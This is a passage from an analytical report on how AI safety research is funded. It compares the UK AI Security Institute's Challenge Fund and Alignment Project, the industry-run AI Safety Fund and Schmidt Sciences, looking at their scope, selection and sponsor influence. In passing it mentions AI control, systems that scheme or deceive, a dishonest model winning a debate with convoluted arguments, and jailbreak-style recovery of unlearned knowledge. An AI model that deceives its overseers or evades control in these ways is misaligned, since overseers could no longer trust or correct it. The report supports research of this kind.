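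The AI Security Institute described the sponsor's duties most fully in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), written for its next call. Sponsors help applicants clarify their objectives, comment on the method and its risks, match the budget to the research, and check the proposal before submission. They can also follow the project after the award.

Suppose a team wants to test whether a chatbot's filters can stop people from getting help with fraud. The sponsor knows that criminals now spread a request over many innocent-looking messages, a tactic the team's test would miss. With a few hours of advice, the team can redesign the experiment before it hires anyone. Under NSF's safety call, the team would have submitted a finished proposal and, if a reviewer had spotted the problem, learned of it only with the decision.

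But the sponsor is a scientist who works for the funder, and most people who hope for £200,000 will take the sponsor's suggestions even when they think their original idea was better. After several weeks, a proposal may match the institute's interests more closely than the published scope required. The arrangement may also have made the invitation to propose other topics less useful, because a team working on something far from the institute's research would need a sponsor who understood it.

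Sponsors could also become attached to the proposals they had helped to write. In the Alignment Project, sponsors judge the expressions of interest, but the institute keeps them off the panel that assesses full applications to avoid "advocacy bias". It isn't clear whether the Challenge Fund had the same rule.

The institute's other condition, that the research "would not otherwise occur without this funding", is hard to apply. Applicants know which answer the institute wants, and it can't observe what they would have done without the grant. A strict reading could also favour a weak team that every other funder had turned down over an excellent team with several possible funders, because the weak team could more easily show need. The test probably works best for useful research that brings little academic credit, such as repeating someone else's experiment on newer models. Reviewers can judge,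 without knowing the applicant's finances, whether anyone has an ordinary reason to do that work.

### What changed during the call

The institute accepted applications to the Challenge Fund for about five months and judged them as they arrived, which let it change the rules while the call was open. In June 2025, it published revised priority areas that followed its own research agenda more closely. It also changed the payment schedule and issued guidance on which costs it would cover, after applicants said the budgets were confusing. Applicants could question the research teams at a second webinar on 12 June.

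Applicants had also suggested ways to make the fund faster, but the AI Security Institute did not include a shorter wait in its list of changes. When the government launched the fund, it said it would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Under the timetable on the institute's website, however, applicants could wait 12 weeks just to hear whether they were on the shortlist. They could then spend up to six weeks writing a full application and wait another 12 weeks for a final decision, so the whole process could last 30 weeks. A small group that has to decide whether to keep a researcher on can't easily wait that long.

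Revising priorities in the middle of a call helps a funder keep up with a field where the most capable models change every few months. NSF's solicitation, which had two fixed deadlines nearly eight months apart, lacked this flexibility. But the institute's change was less fair to the more than 100 teams that had already applied, since they had written for an older list. The institute partly made up for this by inviting people to apply again.

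The new list did not change what was formally eligible. The Contracts Finder (2025) notice from March and the one from July give the same description of the fund, including that other topics are welcome. The institute gave applicants a clearer idea of what it wanted but could still fund other work.

There seems to be no public list of the winners. If the institute spent the full £5 million, it could have made from 25 grants of £200,000 to 100 grants of £50,000. The institute's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the funding programmes it launched or expanded that year had attracted thousands of proposals. Without a list of awards, nobody outside the institute can check how many went to the four areas, which is the most direct way to find out whether the priorities were as flexible as they looked.

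### From Safety to Security

Between the two calls, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute at a security conference in Munich. The government said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

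Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was not reassured. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope and risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed.

Kyle replied to this kind of concern ten days after the Munich speech, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). He argued that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for example through its Fairness Innovation Challenge. Beaumont later described the year differently, as a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit". Both can be partly right, because an institute can continue its main work while dropping less central activities, which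 often include grants to outsiders.

The political language of the two calls is inconclusive. The UK government's announcement of the Challenge Fund, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, mentions the Plan for Change, the government's programme for growth and public services, five times. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, said the research would remove barriers to AI adoption. In the same announcement, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, described alignment and human oversight as open questions in "technical AI safety".

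But ministers had talked about growth well before the institute changed its name. When the Systemic Safety Grants opened in October 2024, Kyle said he was focused on speeding up the adoption of AI, and that public trust was central to this. The institute repeated the argument about trust and growth in its launch post, but left it out of its Challenge Fund page, which described the research.

An applicant therefore had little reason to promise economic growth. The institute asked for a clear path to impact and for work that needed the money, and it accepted proposals from abroad, which would benefit the British economy indirectly at best. Ministers seem to have aimed their language about growth mainly at voters and businesses.

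The priorities themselves are better evidence, and they suggest that security did not simply replace safety. One of the four areas was alignment, which concerns AI systems that do the wrong thing without any criminal or foreign enemy involved. After the change of name, the AI Security Institute also kept societal resilience and human influence, which includes manipulation by AI, among the risks in its research agenda. The second call was more open than the first to researchers who work on models.

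Researchers who study bias had more reason to worry, because the government had just said publicly that the institute would not focus on it. The institute's examples for the Systemic Safety Grants had included AI that reinforces social biases in the emergency services, and transport systems whose biases affect who can get to public services. A team could still have proposed either idea to the Challenge Fund, under societal resilience or as another topic, since the published rules excluded neither. But most researchers would probably have applied elsewhere, without the institute having to reject a proposal.

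## The Alignment Project pools governments, companies and charities in one call

Two days before the Challenge Fund closed, the AI Security Institute opened a much larger call, the Alignment Project. It offered up to £1 million per project, five times the Challenge Fund's limit, but covered only two of that fund's four areas, alignment and control. The institute was also no longer the only funder.

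The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists 16 backers on the project's website. They include the government AI institutes of Britain, Canada and Australia, two other British public funders, four technology companies (Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several charities and investors.

### Why funders might share a call

Research teams usually write a separate proposal for each funder, but the Alignment Project requires only one. Pooling also saves the funders effort. A small charity would struggle to find reviewers who can judge both a mathematical proof and an experiment on human volunteers, but in a coalition it can leave much of that work to the institute.

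Funders also have different rules about what they can pay for, so one may be able to support a project that another can't. For instance, some members of the coalition accept applications from companies, and private investors can buy shares in those companies. The institute recommended that projects it funded directly last no more than six months, while the coalition as a whole recommended up to two years. Amazon Web Services provides computing time.

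In one example from Canada, the AI research institute Amii (2026) reported that two of its researchers' projects had won places in the Alignment Project. The money came from a Canadian AI safety programme run by CIFAR, a research organisation that belongs to the coalition. The researchers therefore got Canadian funding through a British application form, and the Canadian programme did not have to run its own call to find them.

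The main drawback for applicants is that they don't know at the start who will pay them, or on what terms. When some asked whether they could publish their results freely, the AI Security Institute replied that this would depend on the project and the funder. A university that refuses any limit on publication might write a full proposal before it learns that it can't accept the grant. Grantees own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others.

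### Two broad questions and a long list

The published scope begins with two questions, and a project needs to address only one of them:

- How can people stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems attempt them? (This is the field of AI control.)
- How can people design AI systems that don't attempt such actions in the first place? (This is alignment.)

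Almost any AI safety researcher could claim to be working on one of these two questions, but UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* follows them with a detailed list of problems. The list is arranged by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, and includes information theory, computational complexity, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. The institute suggested that readers skip to their own field.

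This arrangement is a sensible way to recruit people from outside AI safety. A mathematician who has never studied AI may not know how to stop a system from attempting something dangerous, but she can recognise a theorem she might be able to prove. Because the institute translates the broad question into her field, she can tell whether she has anything to offer without first learning a new subject.

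The institute also used the list to correct what it saw as a bias in the field. In its launch post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, it wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas that "the AI safety community currently underrates". This is a good reason for a funder to set priorities, because researchers who follow one another's interests can leave important problems untouched. But a community sometimes neglects a problem because it has tried it and made no progress, so a funder that chooses neglected areas has to distinguish these problems from ones that were overlooked.

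### How specific the priorities are

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* contains some of the most precise requests. Many concern debate, a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't easily check. Two systems argue against each other, and a human judge rewards the one that gave the more truthful and useful information. The method should work if lies are easier to attack than to defend. One known weakness is that a dishonest system can win with an argument so complicated that nobody finds the flaw.

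Prover-estimator debate is a newer version meant to avoid this. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. A proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the proof relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. An algorithm that needs 2^n steps for a problem of size n takes about 1,000 steps when n is 10 and more than a billion billion when n is 60, so the proof gives little assurance that anyone could build the estimator. The institute suspected that exponential time was unavoidable. It asked applicants to prove this or find a counterexample, and to look for natural assumptions under which a faster algorithm would work.

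That is one of ten numbered problems about debate. In the same document, the institute also asked for a proof of a single named conjecture and for better ways to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. For example, suppose an AI system offers three reports that its design for a bridge is safe, and each report has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the reports are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If all three rely on the same faulty calculation, it could be as high as 10%, and an engineer who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

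The requests in UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* are almost as specific. One starts from a known result about an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do. Under certain assumptions, the employer's best policy is a simple linear contract, such as a fixed share of what the worker produces. The result assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, which may be false for an AI system. The institute therefore asked for the best arrangement when the employer must weigh the system's usefulness against the chance of a disaster.

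UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks how to reduce the mistakes people make when they rate AI outputs during training. One suggestion is to give more weight to confident raters. If two people slightly prefer answer A and a third is almost certain that B is right, a majority vote would train the model towards A, but a weighted vote could train it towards B. Weighting helps only if people are right more often when they are confident, which a psychologist can test without building an AI system.

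Other parts of the list are much less precise. Under "moonshots", the institute asked for entirely new approaches to building advanced AI and named no specific problems. It said that the amount of detail reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on and did not indicate importance. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist at the time, was, for example, the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate. Applicants may still have doubted that the more detailed topics were no more important to the institute, since its own scientists would read their first submissions.

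### How binding was the list?

The institute wrote on its priorities page that it would be excited to fund projects on the two questions even if they addressed none of the listed problems, and it pointed readers to other organisations' lists. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* is stricter, describing the priorities as the "full scope" of the project. On the form, the institute asked applicants to choose the priority area their proposal mostly focused on.

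One applicant noticed the difference and asked at the webinar whether grants would go only to the listed areas. The AI Security Institute answered that it wanted proposals to align with the priorities but was open to innovative topics relevant to AI safety. The call was therefore somewhat narrower than its two questions but broader than its list of areas. Teams with unlisted ideas still took an added risk by applying.

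At least one award closely matches the list. The institute based two of its economics topics on papers it cited by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They and their colleagues later won a grant to apply the same two branches of economics to AI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The list may have reached the kind of specialist the institute wrote it for, or the institute may already have had these economists in mind.

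### Five criteria, with no averaging

The expression of interest was short. Applicants had 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for the results they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. They could also list five earlier pieces of research. The institute's research sponsors then assessed each eligible submission on five criteria:

- relevance to the project's objectives
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget
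- innovation, meaning more than a small improvement on existing work
- actionability, meaning clear outputs and a route by which someone could use them
- the team's ability to do the work with the money it had asked for.

A successful application had to pass all five criteria, so high scores on some could not make up for failing another. A proposal that scores four fives and a one averages 4.2 out of five, and a funder that uses the average score will probably fund it. If each criterion has a pass mark of three, that proposal fails, while one with five threes passes. If the criteria were independent, a proposal with an 80% chance of passing each would have only a 33% chance of passing all five.

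The rule keeps public money from going to brilliant ideas that nobody on the team can carry out. It fits less well with parts of the institute's own list. In the cognitive science section, the institute asked researchers to reproduce an earlier finding about debates between people, which is valuable but not very innovative, while an innovative proof that some algorithm must be slow has no obvious user. Reviewers could read the criteria generously, and the institute said at the webinar that it would judge expressions of interest "holistically", but applicants still had to guess how strictly it would apply each criterion.

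Shortlisted teams worked with a sponsor to improve their plans, as in the Challenge Fund, and then submitted full proposals. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the proposals, and a selection board made the decisions.

The institute also said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field. One winner, LawZero, is a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is on the project's advisory board. The institute says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. Even without a vote on the awards, an adviser may know better than other applicants what the institute is looking for.

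### One published scope, several private ones

The guidance also lets each funder in the coalition "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The institute did not include those criteria in the guidance, so applicants could not tailor their applications to them.

Suppose the coalition has three members. A government body wants research relevant to national security, a company wants methods it can use on its models within a year, and a charity wants long-term theory. All three agree to the two published questions. The charity can still fund a mathematician's proposal that the company would reject. But a psychologist's proposal that is clearly in scope and passes all five common criteria may get nothing if it interests none of the three.

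The published scope is then only an outer limit, and the coalition funds whatever at least one member wants within it. A member with narrow interests can in effect run a targeted call inside the broad one without announcing it.

Pooling funders helps unusual proposals, because no single funder's preferences decide everything. If three funders each had an independent 30% chance of backing a proposal, the chance that at least one would back it would be 66%. Real funders' preferences overlap, especially when they read the same panel's comments, so the gain is probably smaller.

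The disadvantage is that rejected applicants couldn't learn much, because the institute gave them no individual feedback. The psychologist would not know whether the panel had found a flaw she should fix, or whether no funder happened to want the subject and she should send the proposal elsewhere unchanged. The institute could have helped by publishing a sentence or two about what each funder was looking for.

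### Over 800 applications and 60 awards

The coalition had £15 million when it opened the call in July 2025. By February 2026, new partners had added £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The table compares the success rates with those of the institute's first call. The institute gave only a minimum number of applications, so the true percentages of all applications are slightly lower.

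| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | 101 |
| Share of applications shortlisted | 27% | 13% |
| Funded | 20 | 60 |
| Share of shortlist funded | 24% | 59% |
| Share of applications funded | 7% | 7.5% |

Applicants had about the same overall chance of success in both calls, but the Alignment Project made most of its rejections much earlier. It rejected about seven in eight applicants based on a form that allowed at most 1,200 words of argument. At full length, the forms would have totalled nearly a million words, and the institute had planned to send out results within a week, which left little time to consider unfamiliar ideas.

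On the other hand, few teams spent weeks on a full proposal that was then rejected. Six in ten of the teams invited to write one won a grant, so it was reasonable for a busy professor to accept the invitation and for a sponsor to spend several weeks helping.

If all £27 million went to the 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average. At that rate, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects. This difference is probably the best evidence for the coalition, although some of the later partners might have spent their money on alignment research anyway.

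The winning projects were in just eight countries, according to the UK government. Most of the applications may have come from those countries too, so reviewers didn't necessarily favour them.

The public announcement on 20 February 2026 came 93 days after the last planned decision date in November 2025, but the decisions may not have been late. The funders had to sign agreements with the winners' host organisations, and Amii had its own announcement ready by 19 February, so it must have known the outcome before the public announcement.

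### The second round that did not open

The AI Security Institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August it had replaced that promise with a notice that a similar programme was unlikely. It gave no reason in the notice, and none seems to have appeared since. The institute was the coalition's only organiser. Its staff wrote the priorities, read the first submissions and advised the shortlisted teams, and none of the other 15 backers appears to have taken over that work.

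Some of the people who ran the project have left. In June 2026, Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team, along with researchers from the non-profit Timaeus, announced a new research organisation called Resolution. Co-founder Alex Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The founders' announcement did not mention the second round, so there is no basis for linking the two events.

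Their reasons for starting Resolution bear on how funders should commission research. They argue that different branches of alignment theory need one another's results. For example, a proof that debate leads to honest answers is of little use if training never reaches the state the proof describes, and learning theory is needed to work out whether it will. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six exchanges. The founders therefore want to bring many of the researchers into one organisation, and hope to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

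This is a fair criticism of any programme that divides its money among 60 separate teams, though the founders did not direct it at the Alignment Project and still want independent groups to exist. However, grants can pay for part-time alignment work by people who are unlikely to leave their universities for a new non-profit in Berkeley, such as the economists Bergemann and Morris.

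## The AI Safety Fund asks for narrow projects with industry money

The AI Safety Fund has roughly a third as much money as the Alignment Project, and has spent much of it on one kind of work, testing whether AI models could help people cause serious harm. Several of the fund's backers sell the models that grantees test, so they might steer the research towards subjects they find comfortable.

### Why a small fund might buy missing tests

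AI developers know better than most outsiders which tests they lack. For instance, before releasing a model, a company has to judge whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Its staff can ask the model textbook questions, but good answers are little evidence of whether it could help someone whose experiment has just failed. A virologist could write much harder questions but might never learn that a company needed them.

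A single developer also has little reason to pay for such a test, because its competitors would benefit too. A shared fund splits the cost. People outside the industry may also trust a test from an independent laboratory more than one a company wrote for its own product.

The fund's small size is another reason to ask for narrow projects. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the fund is worth $12 million and has made 23 grants totalling about $9.2 million, an average of $400,000 each. Spread across all of AI safety, that money would pay for very little work on any one subject, whereas a few well-chosen tests could be useful to every developer.

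The Virology Capabilities Test is probably the best example. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built it with a grant from the fund. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Götting and colleagues (2025) reported in *Virology Capabilities Test* that OpenAI's o3 model scored about twice as high as expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities.

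Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial threats. It held them back at first so experts could check whether publishing them would be dangerous.

These tests measure what a model can tell people, but not what people can do with its help. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, therefore paid for a separate laboratory study. Novices would attempt a multi-step procedure, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The Forum let an independent board of biosafety and national security experts decide when to release the results.

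A funder that buys specific tests may be wrong about which ones are missing. Developers can see gaps in the tests they already run, but they may overlook a kind of harm that nobody at the company has thought to test for.

### The first grants went to invited researchers

The four companies announced the fund on 25 October 2023 (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). Their philanthropic partners were two American charities, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, along with Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Later lists of partners name Schmidt Sciences instead of Schmidt.

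The companies wanted the fund to focus on new model evaluations and on red teaming, or probing a system for harmful capabilities or outputs. They had promised the White House earlier that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, and they presented the fund as part of keeping that promise. They also said in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* that the fund would call for proposals within a few months.

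The fund awarded its first grants by invitation. In April 2024, its administrator said the money would go to "solicited grantees" and promised "open call" rounds in future, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Other researchers could only fill in a form to register their interest.

The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in that round. They worked on biosafety evaluations, ways to deal with dangerous capabilities, and methods for identifying deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

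Invitations make some sense for a funder that knows exactly what it wants. Perhaps only a handful of groups can write a good virology test, and a competition would mostly attract proposals from people who can't. Invitations are also quick, and the fund was ready to make its first awards about five months after its launch. But a funder can only invite people it has heard of, and outsiders can't tell whether a better team was available.

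### What the three requests asked for

UCSC (2024), a campus of the University of California, advertised the fund's second round to its researchers as an "open call". Academic laboratories, non-profits, independent researchers and "for-profit mission-driven entities" could apply. The grant-listing website fundsforNGOs noted that the fund could not pay researchers in countries under comprehensive US sanctions.

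The fund split the round into three requests for proposals.

| Request | Opened | Closed | Largest budget | Example topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 | Six |
| Cybersecurity | 18 November 2024 | 20 January 2025 | $600,000 | Four |
| AI agents | 16 December 2024 | 31 January 2025 | $500,000 | Five |

The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) is the most specific about dangerous capabilities. It lists tests of whether a language model could help someone hide work on a biological weapon from the laboratories they hire, or misuse software that designs biological molecules. It also has two topics on prevention. The first is "unlearning", or removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. With existing methods, users could often recover the knowledge through clever prompts or a little further training. The second is building safeguards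 that still work after a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and anyone can modify it.

The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) also specified parts of the method. It asked for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These had to include "robust comparison groups", such as people with internet access or an expert coach.

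The choice of comparison group can change the result a lot. Suppose 10 in 100 novices manage to break into a practice network with no help, 25 do so with the internet and 30 with an AI model. The AI adds 20 percentage points compared with no help but only five compared with the internet. Almost every attacker has the internet, so the second figure is much more useful to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release. A funder that lets applicants choose the method risks funding a study that compares the AI with no help.

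The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents is much broader. Its topics range from cryptographic identities for agents to "emergent" behaviour that nobody designed, and it includes a section on watermarks and other ways to show where a picture or video came from. Some of the research it covers would have fitted the Alignment Project equally well.

In all three areas, the fund described its topics as examples and welcomed other relevant proposals within the same domain. The firm limits were elsewhere:

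- The research had to be technical.
- It had to concern frontier AI models, although the biosecurity request also allowed work on biological design tools.
- It could last no more than a year.
- Applicants had to meet the fund's conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign its grant agreement.

The fund linked to the Forum's website for its definition of a frontier model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines it as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This is fairly broad, since a model can qualify without being the best on the market. The companies' own association had therefore set the limits on which systems grantees could study.

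The cybersecurity and agents requests also limited projects to deployed versions of frontier models, which is practical because outsiders can usually get access to a model only after its release. But the limit excluded research on models that companies use internally before release, where some of the most serious risks may first appear.

The fund listed eight criteria for judging proposals, including practical impact, feasibility, the team's record and plans for handling dangerous findings. It preferred open-source results but accepted limits on access where openness could cause harm. Teams without a record in AI safety could still win funding if their project was "particularly well-scoped and promising", which gave newcomers a reason to propose narrow projects.

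### Eleven winners after a long wait

The Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in the second round in November 2025 and announced the awards on 11 December. Applicants had waited nine or ten months for a decision on projects limited to 12 months.

A delay of that length especially harms narrow projects. A model that led the field in January 2025 would no longer count as frontier once a better one had been in wide use for a year, which could easily happen before a project begun in late 2025 was finished. A mathematician with a grant to study debate would lose much less from the same delay.

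Judging by the titles the Frontier Model Forum published, seven of the 11 winning projects would mainly measure risks through tests, benchmarks or comparisons. Morgan State University, for example, would compare people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools, which is almost exactly the kind of study the fund had asked for. The University of Illinois would test agents that can operate a computer.

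Other projects were less like commissioned tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, would build monitors to detect scheming (an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims) without access to the model's internals. A University of Toronto team would study how agents punish one another for breaking rules, which is closer to social science than to product testing.

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights both won again. They may have had the strongest proposals, since they had already delivered what the fund wanted, but a group that received its first grant by invitation had an advantage in the open competition that followed.

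The awards don't fully match the requests. The Forum named synthetic content as one of the round's subjects, but none of the 11 titles is clearly about it. None is clearly about unlearning or safeguards for open models either. Perhaps few good teams applied, or the reviewers preferred proposals for tests. Outsiders can't tell which without a list of proposals by topic.

### The Forum takes over from Meridian

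The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that had worked on subjects such as climate and public health since 1997, ran the fund for its first year and a half. In its requests, the fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised that applicants critical of those funders could still receive a grant.

Even then, the companies had some involvement. They had planned an advisory committee for Meridian that would include experts from AI companies, outside specialists and experienced grantmakers. But the organisation that ran the competition had no AI developers on its board, or at least none that the Forum mentioned.

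The Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May 2025 that it would close, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a financial crisis worsened by US policy changes that had hurt non-profits, and said it would lay off most of its staff and finish by the end of September. Its reasons were unrelated to the AI Safety Fund, and there is no sign that the companies pushed it out.

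The Forum took over direct management of the fund. On its website, the AI Safety Fund presented this as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research money to new safety priorities. This is also the argument for narrow requests, since a manager that talks to developers every week should know sooner than an outside consultancy which tests they need.

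However, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. Its member companies fund it and their representatives oversee it. The annual report lists six board members, from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024 and are not among the fund's listed supporters, but they now help oversee the Forum, which manages the fund.

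Teams in the second round applied in January 2025, when the fund had an outside administrator, but received their answer from the companies' association. The Forum described a "rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers or say how much of the review Meridian had finished. If Meridian's evaluators had already ranked the proposals, the change of administrator may have made almost no difference to the result.

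The grantees are still outside organisations, as independent as before, and several study behaviour that would embarrass a developer if they found it. However, the person who decides which grants to approve is no longer separate from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum used to describe the fund as "administered independently" on its website. The current page omits the phrase and mentions neither outside reviewers nor a conflict-of-interest policy.

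### Do sponsors steer research?

A company can influence research without suppressing findings by funding only questions whose possible answers are acceptable to it. Even if each grantee does honest, careful work, researchers as a whole may learn little about the subjects that no sponsor chose.

Industry funding has also influenced research agendas in other fields. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Alice Fabbri and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 studies, many of them about medicine, food and tobacco. Nineteen compared research topics by source of funding and found that industry tended to favour work on products and activities it could sell. The other 17 used companies' internal documents to describe how companies had promoted research topics that supported their legal and political positions, sometimes changing the direction of a whole field.

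The parallel with AI safety is imperfect, because a drug company that pays for a trial hopes to sell the drug, while an AI company that pays for a virology test may learn that it has to delay a model. The review's second group of studies is probably more relevant, because a company that expects regulation has an interest in which risks lawmakers worry about, whatever any single test finds.

There is less evidence about AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that more than half of the computer scientists with traceable funding at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common such funding is, but not that it changed what anyone studied.

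Ilan Strauss and colleagues (2025) came closer to addressing that question in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study also found gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features. For companies, though, it covered only their own research, and they may fund different work by outsiders.

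The AI Safety Fund's scope resembles this pattern. Biological weapons and cyber-attacks are serious dangers, but the person at fault is usually a criminal who misuses the product. The fund did not, for example, ask for research on whether chatbots make lonely people dependent on them, which could threaten a company's ordinary business.

However, public and industry funders most likely choose similar subjects because both consider them urgent. The UK AI Security Institute also made misuse a priority in the Challenge Fund, although it sells no models and has no reason to protect the companies' revenue. Some of the AI Safety Fund's other topics, such as agents that behave in unexpected ways, concern faults in the companies' own products.

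The restriction to technical research is harder to explain away. A team could not easily have used the money to study whether companies follow their own safety policies, or whether competition leads them to release models too early. The promise about critical views protected an applicant who had criticised Google and wanted to build a cybersecurity test, but it did not make Google's conduct an eligible research topic.

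### How good are the safeguards?

Funders usually rely on outside reviewers to limit a sponsor's influence. If the funder follows their advice, reviewers can stop a company from rewarding a weak proposal or blocking a strong one. They cannot change the scope of the call, because they see only the proposals that researchers thought worth submitting.

Philanthropic co-funders can help earlier, when the funders agree on topics. A foundation with no stake in AI can object if a company wants to leave a topic out. Its influence depends partly on how much it pays, and the Forum does not appear to have published each funder's share. Some co-funders also had ties to the industry. When Anthropic announced its first large investment round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant.

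OpenAI has given a more direct assurance about the Alignment Project, saying that its money does not affect which projects are selected. This is plausible for the first round, because the government announced OpenAI's contribution three months after the institute had planned to finish its decisions. If OpenAI joined after the reviewers had finished, its money could only have increased the number of projects funded.

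The assurance still comes from the donor itself, and companies often agree to such contributions well before they announce them. The coalition's rules also let each funder score proposals by its own criteria, so OpenAI promised more restraint than the rules required. A rule binding every company in the coalition would be a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's promise.

| | AI Safety Fund under Meridian | AI Safety Fund under the Forum | Alignment Project | NSF safety call |
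|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who manages selection | An outside non-profit | The companies' association | A government institute | A government agency |
| Funders' formal role | Company experts on a planned advisory committee | Company staff on the manager's board | May score proposals separately | Private partners could observe, without a vote |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Applicants had to meet a published policy | None on the fund's page | Checks from the first quality review | Partners' staff could not take part in proposals |

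NSF's written rules had the strongest separation, although its private partners were charities with no AI models to sell. Under Meridian, the AI Safety Fund had reasonable rules for an industry fund and made an unusually explicit promise to critics. Its published safeguards are now the weakest of the four.

Companies have recently funded safety research in other ways too. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own platform, for safety research on open models. The list of topics is deliberately incomplete, but researchers can spend the credits only on Tinker, so the form of payment limits them more than the topics do. Google DeepMind, by contrast, joined a charity, a public agency and Schmidt Sciences in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which is about the same size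 as the AI Safety Fund.

### What the Forum could disclose

The Forum could settle much of the argument by publishing a few records, most usefully the early drafts of the topic lists with a note of who proposed or removed each subject. Readers could then see whether a company had removed an awkward topic. The worry about scope would largely disappear if Meridian's staff wrote the lists and the companies changed little.

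The Forum could also publish the reviewers' ranking next to the final awards, with the names of rejected applicants removed. A close match would show that its staff had not overruled the experts to suit its members. A sentence would usually be enough to explain any departure from the ranking.

Success rates by topic would also help, but only over several rounds. About 11% of the proposals in the second round won funding. At that rate, 20 proposals that could embarrass a funder would all fail about 10% of the time by chance, so that result would prove little. With 40 such proposals, the probability falls to about 1%, and the Forum would need to explain why none had won.

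The fund has at most $2.8 million left after its two rounds, enough for about seven more grants of average size. The Frontier Model Forum has reserved the money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks but hasn't said which bottlenecks or how it will choose the researchers. Its *Publications* page, which lists new work up to the end of July 2026, shows no further awards. If the Forum invites grantees, as the fund did in 2024, outsiders will have no published request for proposals to examine, and an association of companies will have chosen both the research questions and the researchers.

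## Schmidt Sciences publishes a research agenda and takes applicants from anywhere

Schmidt Sciences has been much more explicit than the Frontier Model Forum about the research it wants. It attached a research agenda to its 2026 call, Science of Trustworthy AI, and invited universities and non-profits in any country to apply. The agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, has 38 headings, most of them followed by several questions. Applicants had to show that their work would advance the scientific aim behind these questions, but they did not have to answer any of them as written.

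### Why a foundation might publish an agenda

A private foundation can take sides in a scientific argument more easily than a government agency, because it doesn't have to justify its choice to taxpayers. In its agenda, Schmidt Sciences argues that current training methods often improve how AI models behave in familiar conditions without changing what the models have learned. It compares frontier AI development to alchemy, saying that companies add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour will emerge.

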